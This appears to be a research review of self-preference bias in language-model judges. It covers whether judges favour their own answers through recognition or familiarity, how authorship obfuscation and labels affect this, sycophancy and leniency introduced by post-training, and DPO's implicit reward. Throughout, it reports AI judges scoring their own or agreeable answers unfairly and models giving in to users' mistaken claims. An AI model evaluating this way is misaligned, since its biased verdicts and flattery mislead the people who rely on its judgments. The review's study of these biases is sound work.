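If self-preference comes from recognition, a change in perplexity would matter only if it helped the judge identify its own text. It might not, since perplexity was almost unrelated to the small tuned Llama's answers about authorship. Falsely labelling a judge's own answer as another model's should reduce its preference for that answer if recognition matters, but not if only familiarity does, because the text is unchanged.

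### Hiding the author

If judges favour answers because they recognise them, disguising those answers should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. Five tuned judges then compared pairs of these answers in which exactly one was right. The main results cover harmful cases, where the judge's own answer was wrong.

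A separate model replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. All five judges then picked the correct answer more often in harmful cases, and they recognised their own answers less often, especially the stronger models. The edits did not seem to make the answers worse, since they had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers, and 2,500 human comparisons showed no difference in quality between the original and edited versions.

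Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges. The table shows, in percent, how often each judge picked the correct answer in harmful cases and how often it identified its own answer across all cases.

| Judge | Correct verdicts: before / after edit | Recognition: before / after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 / 33.5 | 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 / 32.2 | 67.0 / 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 / 31.4 | 76.2 / 72.9 |
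| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 / 63.9 | 46.2 / 42.8 |

The edits helped all four, but changes in recognition don't explain how much each improved. Mistral rarely identified its own answers, yet it chose them in 73% of harmful cases. Its verdicts improved the most, though its recognition fell by only about one point. Something similar happened when the researchers restyled code without changing what it did. On about 22 problems where Llama-3.3-70B had failed and GPT-3.5 had succeeded, restyling Llama's code raised the share of correct verdicts from 23% to 55%, while recognition stayed at about 14%. Llama may have been responding to the code's style without being able to identify the code as its own.

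These edits can't separate recognition from familiarity, because replacing words a model chose usually makes the text less predictable to that model. Either account would explain the drop in self-preference.

In a second test, the judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers were in its own words. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased, although the bias should have nearly disappeared if style or perplexity drove it. Mahbub and Feng suggest that with the differences in style gone, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. A judge that repeats the mistake it made when answering can favour its own answer without recognising the text or finding it familiar.

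To see whether style or belief had more influence on the judge, the team paired the judge's wrong option with reasoning written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with reasoning written by the judge. After this swap, the three stronger judges picked the correct option more often, and the two weaker ones picked it less often. The stronger judges may favour their own style, but they may also have written better arguments for the correct option than the rival did.

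When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for guessing to three judges on the same questions, only Llama-4-Scout still showed a significant excess, of 6.5 points.

### Testing both accounts on the same judges

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested recognition and familiarity together. Its judges decided whether an answer met specific requirements, such as passing a software test or containing no commas. The researchers measured how often a judge marked a failed requirement as met. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

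To test familiarity, all the answers were sorted by perplexity for each of nine open models, and the most predictable quarter was examined. If familiarity explained all the self-preference, the self-preference ratio in that quarter should be close to 1. It was 1.48 on programming problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.61. On medical conversations it was 1.03, and on simple instructions it was 0.94, which is not clearly different from 1. So familiarity doesn't seem to explain all the self-preference on programming. But a quarter of the answers is broad, and the judge's own answers could still be the most predictable ones within it. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be useful.

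Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own answers that it recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. The gap was smaller on medical conversations (1.01 and 0.78), and on simple instructions (1.16 and 1.09) the confidence intervals overlapped.

The programming result is the strongest support for the idea that recognition influences verdicts in an ordinary judging task, but the cause could run the other way. A judge may claim answers as its own because they look correct to it, and it will also be more likely to mark those answers correct when they are wrong. Splitting other models' answers by whether the judge claimed them would help test this. If the judge were just as lenient towards the answers it falsely claimed, its leniency would not depend on actual authorship.

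*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* gives cleaner evidence that beliefs about authorship can affect a score. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rated all the sets on a seven-point scale. Because the elements were already written, no model could recognise its own phrasing. Without labels, the eight judges whose ratings varied enough to be useful favoured their own sets by 0.003 points, after adjusting for set quality and judge strictness. Labelling a set "your own selection" instead of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of which model had chosen it.

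The team argues that familiarity should have produced some self-preference even without labels, because each model had a distinctive pattern of choices. This is a weak test of the perplexity explanation, because the wording was the same for every model and the elements appeared in random order. A model's own set may therefore have been no more predictable to it than any other.

In a follow-up with research proposals, a "self" label raised the overall score but lowered the score for feasibility. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found a related effect in word-association tests, where models favoured the name of whichever model they identified as. These experiments show that judges can give something a higher score because they identify it as their own, but most judges see unsigned answers and would have to infer who wrote them.

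### How much of the chain has anyone tested?

Familiarity can explain an effect of tuning only if tuning makes a model's own answers more predictable to it, relative to other answers, and that difference changes its verdicts. No published experiment appears to test both steps. G. and Lindsey compared base and tuned models on a measure of confidence related to predictability, but collected no verdicts. Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity and verdicts on the same answers, but did not compare any judge with its base version. The recognition account has the same gap, because Panickssery and colleagues changed recognition directly, using training that developers would not use to build an assistant.

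The data for a first test of familiarity already exist. Chen and colleagues released the answers and verdicts of five base models and their tuned versions, and all ten models are open, so anyone can calculate the perplexities. For each request, a researcher could measure how much tuning changed the perplexity gap between the judge's answer and the rival's, and check whether the judge's preference for its own answer changed with it. The own-version pairs, where both judges read the same answers, would be the best place to start.

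## Does training toward agreeableness make judges lenient toward familiar answers?

A judge can favour its own text because it recognises it or finds it predictable, but post-training toward agreeableness may also make it reluctant to find fault, especially with answers that resemble its own. This explanation requires both that such training makes judges lenient and that their leniency favours familiar text. Many tuned judges are lenient, but the main studies of this leniency didn't compare them with their base versions, so they don't show that tuning caused it. There is less support for the claim that leniency favours familiar text. In one large study, the judge with the strongest self-preference was strict with other models' answers. Some tuned judges also underrate their own answers.

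### Why general leniency cancels out

Suppose judge $j$ gives answer $r$ the mark

$$M_j(r) = Q(r) + c_j + b_j\,I_j(r),$$

where $Q(r)$ is the mark the answer deserves, $c_j$ is the judge's leniency toward every answer, and $I_j(r)$ is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if it didn't. The term $b_j$ is the judge's self-preference. When the judge compares its own answer $r_j$ with a rival's answer $r_k$, its choice depends on the difference between the two marks:

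$$M_j(r_j) - M_j(r_k) = Q(r_j) - Q(r_k) + b_j.$$

The leniency cancels out when a judge compares two answers. In single-answer grading, it raises the marks for the judge's own answers and for other models' answers by the same amount.

Suppose a judge's own answer deserves a 6 and a rival's deserves a 7, but the judge gives them a 7 and an 8. It has overrated both answers by one point, so its self-preference is zero. Someone who saw only the score for the judge's own answer would mistake this leniency for self-preference. The same argument applies to familiar text in general if $I_j(r)$ marks familiar answers instead of the judge's own.

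Equal leniency toward both answers cancels out when they are compared, unless marks reach the top of the scale. If the judge's own answer deserves an 8 out of 10 and the rival's deserves a 10, one extra point raises the first to 9 but can't raise the second, so the gap shrinks from two points to one. This helps the weaker answer regardless of who wrote it.

The agreeableness explanation probably requires leniency to work as a threshold, with the judge deducting marks only when it is confident enough of a fault. Suppose a judge is 80% confident of the faults in a rival's answer but only 60% confident of those in its own, because it reasons the same way when it judges as when it writes. With a threshold of 50%, it penalises both answers and shows no self-preference. If training raises the threshold to 70%, it penalises only the rival's answer. At 90%, it penalises neither, and the self-preference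 disappears. Agreeableness training could therefore increase self-preference, but only in a judge that is already less confident about faults in its own answers, and only until the threshold exceeds its confidence in the rival's faults.

### Does post-training make models more agreeable?

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from because they have measured two different behaviours. By its account, Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large base models already agreed with opinions the user stated in the prompt, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied tuned assistants and traced sycophancy to the preference model's tendency to score answers higher when they agree with the user.

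Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test both behaviours in 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including four base models. In one test, the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or an alternative.

For the first test, the team measured separately how strongly the model favored its original answer and how far a suggestion moved it. If $p(a)$ is the probability of the original answer and $p(x)$ is the probability of the suggested one, the original answer's lead is $\log\,[p(a)/p(x)]$. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 1.5 can overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 4. Post-training multiplied the leads by roughly 2 to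 20, so tuned models switched less often than base models, although the suggestions didn't push them any less. The base models also ranked sources in much the same order as their tuned versions, with a professor above a stranger who is usually wrong.

The second test gave the opposite result. The three base models that could be scored abandoned 20% or less of their answers at nearly every confidence level. The released tuned models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held with the highest confidence.

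Judging an unsigned answer is more like the first test, because the answer is a claim in the prompt and nobody objects to the judge's verdict. So a judge has little occasion to show the kind of sycophancy that post-training most clearly adds. A model that gives in easily may also have learned to avoid criticizing in general, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Other comparisons of base and tuned models have mixed results. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 models with up to 32 billion parameters by putting misleading statements in the prompt. Tuning could make small models less robust to these statements, but it usually made large ones more robust. Tuning mainly strengthened the model's initial preference for the correct answer, as in Yao and colleagues' first test.

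Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report a much larger difference in the other direction. They used seven kinds of misleading cues, including suggested answers, distracting facts and wrongly labelled examples. Four of their five base models gave in to the cues only 0.2% to 3.9% as often as their tuned versions did. The fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, gave in about one and a half times as often as its tuned version.

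This seems to conflict with the results of Yao and colleagues, who tested four of the same five model families and found that base models switched more readily than tuned ones when the prompt suggested an answer. The prompt format may partly explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues gave base models the same prompts as the tuned ones and counted a switch only if the model had answered correctly without the cue. If a base model answered few questions correctly in that format, few of its answers could count as switches.

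The effect of the preference step also varies between models. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model dropped a correct answer after the user challenged it, but they didn't test base models. In OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO. In Tülu-3-8B, it fell slightly at the same stage. Yao and colleagues also found that DPO made Tülu 3 give in less.

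How often OLMo gave in when challenged depended heavily on which models wrote its training answers. In about half of its preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced this to 0.6%. Yet Blank and colleagues found no explicit examples of a model giving in to a user in the preference data. OLMo seems to have picked up the tendency from subtle differences between the two models' answers.

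According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), preference training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are more common among high-reward answers than among the base model's answers overall. For example, suppose 30% of a base model's answers endorse a user's mistake. Training toward high scores will make endorsement more common if 40% of the highest-scoring answers endorse the mistake, and less common if only 20% do.

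All these experiments measure agreement with a claim. Blank and colleagues distinguish this from sycophantic praise, which is closer to what a lenient judge does. A direct test would have base and tuned models mark the same essay, with and without a note that the user wrote it or likes it. De Marez and colleagues included prompts that described the user, for example as a child or a professor, without endorsing an answer. These descriptions changed under 1% of answers, but the models were answering factual questions, not marking work.

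### Judges that accept bad answers

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses "agreeableness" to describe judges' tendency to accept invalid feedback as well as valid feedback. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by students, and then all 14 classified each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. People checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by every judge.

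This is strong evidence that tuned judges accept bad work, at least on this task. It isn't evidence that agreeableness training is the cause, because none of the judges were base models. Another possible explanation is that accepting an item when in doubt was a sensible policy, since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time, while one that accepted 96% of the valid items and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would be right only 90.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at rejecting invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so it was right 81.5% of the time overall. However, nobody had told the judges how rare invalid feedback was.

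The prompt also said that a teaching assistant had written the feedback. Models give more weight to claims from credible sources, and Yao and colleagues found this in base models too. Some of the apparent agreeableness may therefore be deference to the teaching assistant. Removing the label, or attributing the feedback to a student, would test this.

The earlier *Judging the Judges* (Thakur et al., 2024), which is not the 2026 position-bias paper of the same title, separates a judge's accuracy from its leniency. In its model, a judge reaches the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability $P_+$. The judge then accepts a share $(1-P_c)P_+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $(1-P_c)(1-P_+)$ of right ones. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the study's estimates.

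| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

The three judges are about equally accurate, but they err in different directions. JudgeLM, a model fine-tuned specifically for judging, is harsh. So fine-tuning doesn't always produce a lenient judge, and the kind of training probably matters. These figures don't compare any model with its base version, so they can't show how much of the leniency was there before post-training.

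Neither study reports whether judges were more lenient with their own answers. Jain and colleagues' data could be used to test this, because six of their judges also wrote feedback that people checked. Each wrote between 40 and 123 invalid items. If a judge accepts 80% of other models' invalid feedback and 95% of its own, it shows both agreeableness and self-preference, while a judge that accepts 80% of each shows only agreeableness.

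### Are lenient judges the ones that favour themselves?

With pass-or-fail criteria, researchers can measure both general leniency and self-preference in the same judge. Pombal and colleagues divide the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed answers by its average rate for unrelated models, which adjusts for judges that are lenient with everyone. These are the results for seven of the 12 judges, all of them tuned, on programming tests and on criteria for medical conversations.

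| Judge | Correct verdicts, programming | Ratio, programming | Ratio, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.83 | 1.12 |

Agreeableness doesn't easily explain GPT-5's programming result. GPT-5 can't have passed more than 100% of its own failed answers, so a ratio of 20.15 means it passed at most about 5% of other models' failed answers. It was strict with every unrelated model and much less strict with itself, rather than agreeable in general.

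GPT-5's mistakes might be harder to spot than other models'. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often all the judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, and it dropped to zero in the easiest. More likely, GPT-5 repeats the misunderstanding that led it to write the faulty program. This would make its own faults hard for it to detect, as in the threshold example, but its strictness elsewhere suggests that the threshold itself was low.

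A low ratio doesn't show that a lenient judge treats its own answers fairly. A judge that passes 75% of other models' failures can't have a ratio above 1.33, even if it passes all of its own. A strict judge that passes 2% of others' failures and 4% of its own has a ratio of 2, although the difference is only two percentage points. Reporting the two rates separately would be clearer.

On simple instructions that a program can check, Pombal and colleagues found clearly more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they marked answers one at a time. General leniency can't explain this difference, because it cancels out in a comparison. The team suggests that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it sees the two side by side.

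Yang and colleagues also had judges directly compare answers of nearly equal quality. They kept only judges that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large, so the bias they measured is unlikely to come from leniency or guessing. Asking judges to compare the answers on separate dimensions, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. At least part of the bias therefore depends on how the question is asked, not just on a fixed disposition from training.

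### Judges that underrate their own answers

Some tuned judges underrate their own answers. If training toward agreeableness made judges lenient toward familiar answers, they should overrate these answers or rate them the same as others. Yang and colleagues allow for underrating by defining self-preference bias as a tendency to favour or disfavour one's own output.

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten tuned models answer the same requests and judge the answers in pairs. They compared the score each model gave itself with the average score it received from the other nine. On the team's own set of 100 requests, self-scores ranged from 21% below that average to 56% above it. On 500 requests from ArenaHard, a public collection, they ranged from 38% below for GPT-4o to 90% above for GLM-4-Flash.

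The relative percentages make the two extremes look more different than they are. In the win rates that Zhang and colleagues plotted, GPT-4o gave itself 26% of the wins and the other judges gave it 42%. GLM-4-Flash gave itself 34%, and the others gave it 18%. Both differences are 16 percentage points, which is a larger fraction of GLM-4-Flash's 18% than of GPT-4o's 42%.

GLM-4-Flash overrates its own answers more clearly than any other model in this experiment, but this may not be bias, because guessing could account for all of it. If it guessed on half of the comparisons and agreed with the other judges on the rest, it would give itself exactly 34% of the wins. Guessing can't explain GPT-4o's result, the clearest case of underrating, because it would have moved GPT-4o's share up towards 50%, not down to 26%.

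The other judges may be overrating GPT-4o's answers. The experiment compares a judge with other models rather than with people, and those models may share a preference for GPT-4o's style that GPT-4o lacks. But this would also be hard to reconcile with the agreeableness explanation, since that style should be more familiar to GPT-4o than to any other model.

The Llama 4 judges are another exception. On the medical criteria, their ratios were 0.80 and 0.71, so they were less likely to excuse a failure in their own answers than in answers from unrelated models. The ratios were almost the same, 0.82 and 0.71, when Pombal and colleagues compared the judges' answers only with those from models of similar quality, so weaker answers don't explain the result. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, the same change raised the ratio from 0.90 to 1.13, so its apparent severity toward its own answers came from the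 choice of comparison.

A judge with a ratio below 1 can still give itself too high a total score. Llama 4 Scout rated itself 2.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for its average error across all models. Its own answers failed many criteria, so even a lower rate of undeserved passes could add up to more points. Llama 4 Maverick's error in scoring itself was almost exactly the same as its average error.

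Both Llama judges favoured their own answers on programming but were harder on them in the medical conversations. A general reluctance to criticise familiar text should have pushed both results in the same direction. Agreeableness could still be the explanation if, for example, tuning also makes some models modest or self-critical. That explanation would also depend on self-recognition, because a judge reading unsigned answers can be modest about its own work only if it can identify it.

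### Varying agreeableness in training

None of these studies trains a model to be more or less agreeable and then measures its self-preference. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on preference pairs from different combinations of writers, and the models varied widely in how readily they gave in. Those models could then be used as judges to measure their self-preference.

Each trained model could grade a fixed set of answers with known faults, some written by itself and some by unrelated models. If training toward agreeableness makes judges lenient, the most agreeable models should excuse more faults in all the answers. If the leniency also favours familiar text, the gap between the share of faults they excuse in their own answers and the share they excuse in other models' answers should widen as agreeableness increases. Only the second result would support the explanation. The experiment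 should report both rates, because the ratio between them could fall simply as the judges became more lenient.

The main difficulty is that the training changes more than agreeableness. Larger models tended to give in more often, so a model trained to prefer their answers may also become more capable, and one trained on swapped labels learns to imitate a very weak writer. Either change could affect how well the model judges. If every model also graded the same set of answers, written by the model they all started from before DPO, differences in the text wouldn't affect the comparison. The researchers would still need to match the models on judging accuracy before attributing any remaining difference to agreeableness.

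## Is the preference step responsible, or the rest of post-training?

Comparing a base judge with its released tuned version can't isolate the effect of the preference step, but the mathematics of DPO gives a reason to suspect that step in particular. DPO training gives a model a scoring rule that, on average, rates the model's own answers above those of the model it started from. In the one model where researchers checked, however, the verdicts it gave when prompted were almost unrelated to this rule. The few experiments that vary the training on a fixed base model also change the data, so they can't show that the preference step is responsible.

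### The reward inside a DPO model

RLHF trains a separate reward model to score answers. DPO does without one, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the tuned language model then contains an equivalent score, the implicit reward. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

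Here $\pi$ is the probability the tuned model gives the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the reference model gives it. The reference is usually the version saved after supervised fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the tuned model close to the reference. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. An answer therefore has a high implicit reward if preference training made it more probable.

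A model mostly writes the answers that training made more probable, so its own answers tend to have a higher implicit reward than the reference model's. Without the prompt term, the two averages are

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \le 0.$$

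KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is never negative.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, the tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The implicit reward is 0.1 × log(0.8/0.5) = 0.047 for A and 0.1 × log(0.2/0.5) = −0.092 for B. The average reward is about +0.019 for the tuned model's answers and −0.022 for the reference model's. The two models give different answers half the time, and in 80% of those cases the tuned model's answer has the higher reward.

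These numbers are small because the whole answer is a single choice. In a longer answer, the log ratios add up across tokens. If the tuned model gave each token of its own answer a log probability 0.05 higher than the reference model did, a 200-token answer would have an implicit reward of 0.1 × 200 × 0.05 = 1.

This is self-preference only if the implicit reward overstates the quality of the tuned model's answers. If A really is better, the tuned model writes better answers than the reference model, and its higher average is warranted. The reward would be biased if, for example, the people who labelled the training pairs rated A higher than its content justified because they liked its friendly tone.

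The inequalities also hold for any two models, however they were trained. The log ratio between a supervised fine-tuned model and its base model favours the fine-tuned model's own answers too. DPO differs only because it fits the ratio to people's choices, so it is reasonable to read the ratio as a judgment of quality.

The inequalities also don't cover a third model's answers, which a judge usually has to compare with its own. In the example, a rival that always answered A would average 0.047, more than twice the tuned model's 0.019, so the implicit reward would favour the rival.

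### Do verdicts follow the implicit reward?

A judge normally generates its verdict from a prompt rather than computing a log ratio, and DPO doesn't directly train that verdict to match the implicit reward.

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B through three rounds of DPO on its own labels. After each round, they checked whether the model's prompted scores and its implicit reward preferred the same answer. On new pairs, the two disagreed 49.5%, 50.3% and 52.5% of the time. Two unrelated verdicts would disagree about half the time, so the implicit reward did not help predict the prompted verdict.

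Even on the pairs from the previous round of training, the disagreement was 48% to 50%. DPO had just fitted the implicit reward to the labels on those pairs, so it should stay close to them. Zhou and colleagues therefore think this figure mostly reflects disagreement between the current judge and the previous round's judge, which had supplied the labels.

The experiment is a limited test of self-preference. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so many pairs were probably close, and a 7-billion-parameter model is a weak judge. A larger model's verdicts might follow its implicit reward better when only one of the answers is its own.

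To fix the inconsistency, Zhou and colleagues added a penalty that trains the verdict and the implicit reward to agree, and ran DPO only on pairs where the two agreed. This raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 14%. The penalty could also transfer the implicit reward's preference for the model's own answers to the model's verdicts. Measuring self-preference with and without the penalty would test this.

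### Different training on the same base model

Chen and colleagues trained base Llama-3.1-8B and base Qwen2.5-7B on the same UltraChat-200k conversations, using only supervised fine-tuning. Each model then judged its own answers against the other's. The first four rows of this table are in percent or percentage points, and the last is the sum of the two DBG scores, which doesn't depend on the panel.

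| | Base | SFT on UltraChat | Instruct release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: own verdict / panel | 44.4 / 33.9 | 45.8 / 43.7 | 54.0 / 47.9 |
| Llama: DBG score | 10.5 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen: own verdict / panel | 68.2 / 66.1 | 57.4 / 56.3 | 59.7 / 52.1 |
| Qwen: DBG score | 2.1 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Sum of the two scores | 12.6 | 3.2 | 13.7 |

The paper's text attributes the scores of 10.5 and 2.1 to the Instruct releases, but its plot shows that they belong to the base models.

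Llama's fall from 10.5 to 2.1 is larger than the roughly 7 points that chance could produce. The Instruct scores are 4.0 and 6.5 points above the UltraChat scores, and neither difference alone is clearly larger than chance could produce. The difference is clearer when the scores are summed, to 13.7 for Instruct and 3.2 for UltraChat. If the two judges in a pair disagree on 30% of the 500 requests, the difference between the sums has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is about three standard errors from zero.

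These results don't establish that supervised fine-tuning reduces self-preference and preference fine-tuning restores it, because the Instruct releases differ from the UltraChat models in data as well as method. Chen and colleagues trained both UltraChat models on the same conversations because they expected this to make the models' answers and judgments more alike, while Meta and Alibaba each used their own data. Two judges with the same preferences give nearly the same verdicts, so their scores will sum to nearly zero however they acquired those preferences.

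The UltraChat models may also be less decisive judges. Llama gave its own answers 45.8% of the wins and Qwen gave those same answers 42.6%, both fairly close to the even split that guessing would produce.

Training two more versions of each model would help separate these explanations. The first version would go through supervised fine-tuning on data that the other model never saw. The second would start from the UltraChat version and go through DPO, with both models using the same preference pairs. If the sum rose only when the data differed, the training method would matter little. If it rose after DPO on shared pairs, that would be evidence that the preference step is responsible.

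Chen and colleagues also compared three tuned models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The first is Alibaba's ordinary Instruct release. DeepSeek made the second by training the base model to imitate the output of its reasoning model R1 (distillation). The third, QwQ-32B, is a reasoning model that Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning. Each judged its own answers against those of tuned Llama-3.1-70B, without seeing either model's reasoning.

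| Judge | Own verdict / panel | DBG score | Sum with Llama's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8 / 60.2 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| R1 distillation | 53.8 / 49.0 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0 / 92.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

The paper's text gives the score of 2.6 to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but its table shows the 32B model.

The distilled model learned by imitation and has the highest score. This is only weak evidence against the view that self-preference comes from the preference step, because the 2.2-point gap between the distilled model and the Instruct release is well within chance, and their sums are almost the same. DeepSeek-V3, one of the three panel members, comes from the developer of R1. If DeepSeek-V3 favours answers in R1's style, the panel gave the distilled model too many wins, and the model's real self-preference is higher than 4.8.

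QwQ's low score is weak evidence of low bias. The panel gave QwQ 92.4% of the wins, so its score couldn't have exceeded 7.6 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, assuming the same quality gap on every request, a bias large enough to produce the distilled model's score of 4.8 points would produce a score of only about 1.2 for QwQ.

### Following a bias through the stages

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, OLMo-3 became more confident on its own text after supervised fine-tuning, before any DPO. Nobody appears to have traced self-preference through the same stages, but there are results for other biases.

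*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, with plain-text prompts, the bias stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning, jumped at DPO and didn't change during reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning version, went through the same kinds of training, but its bias stayed near the base model's level throughout.

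The preference pairs for Instruct ranked chat answers, while those for Think compared a strong reasoner's output with a weak one's on reasoning tasks. So the bias seems to come from what the pairs reward rather than from DPO itself. If self-preference works the same way, preference fine-tuning could increase it in one model and leave it unchanged in another.

A different set of biases built up more gradually in OLMo-3-7B. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a total bias proportion of 17.8% in the base model, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest increase, but DPO and reinforcement learning each raised the proportion further.

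DPO might have a large effect only because supervised fine-tuning came before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five training paths. All begin with supervised fine-tuning. One stops there, one continues with DPO, and one continues with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The other two use both, in opposite orders. Earlier stages mostly use balanced data, so that the model usually has no strong preference when the last stage begins.

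The same five paths would suit an experiment on self-preference, but the researchers would have to measure self-preference at the start of each stage and subtract it from the level at the end. Balanced data can prevent a preference between two groups of people, but a model may favour its own answers before any post-training, as base Llama-3.1-70B did.

### Learning from a model's answers or from its labels

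Developers often train new models on text from existing ones, and a new model could pick up the existing model's preferences as well as its style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers, so each of the three large models had one "student" per base model. The large models then judged the students against each other on 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0.

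The preference leakage score measures how much more each judge favours its own student than the other judge does. Say judge 1 gives its student a share $a$ of the wins, and judge 2 gives its own student a share $b$. If every comparison has a winner, the team's formula simplifies to

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{a + b - 1}{4m(1-m)}, \qquad m = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2},$$

where $m$ is the average share the two judges give the first student. When the students are evenly matched, $m$ is 0.5 and the score is simply $a + b - 1$, the same sum that avoids the panel in Chen and colleagues' data. A score of 23.6% then means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins.

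| Judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. The measure doesn't show which judge in a pair is biased, and it misses any preference the two judges share. GPT-4o and Llama may lack a large score as a pair because they have similar preferences, or because neither favours its own student.

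For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on Mistral, Li and colleagues also compared three ways of learning from the large model.

| Method | What the large model supplied | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Answers to imitate | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO | Choices between two answers | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| In-context learning | Four example answers in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

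Supervised fine-tuning appears to pass on far more bias than preference fine-tuning, but the large model wrote the training answers for the first and only labelled pairs of answers for the second. Each label carries at most one bit of information, far less than an answer with hundreds of tokens in the large model's style. The DPO students had also already gone through supervised fine-tuning on human-written data. A fairer test would use the same pairs for both methods, training one student to imitate the answers the large model chose and another to prefer them by DPO.

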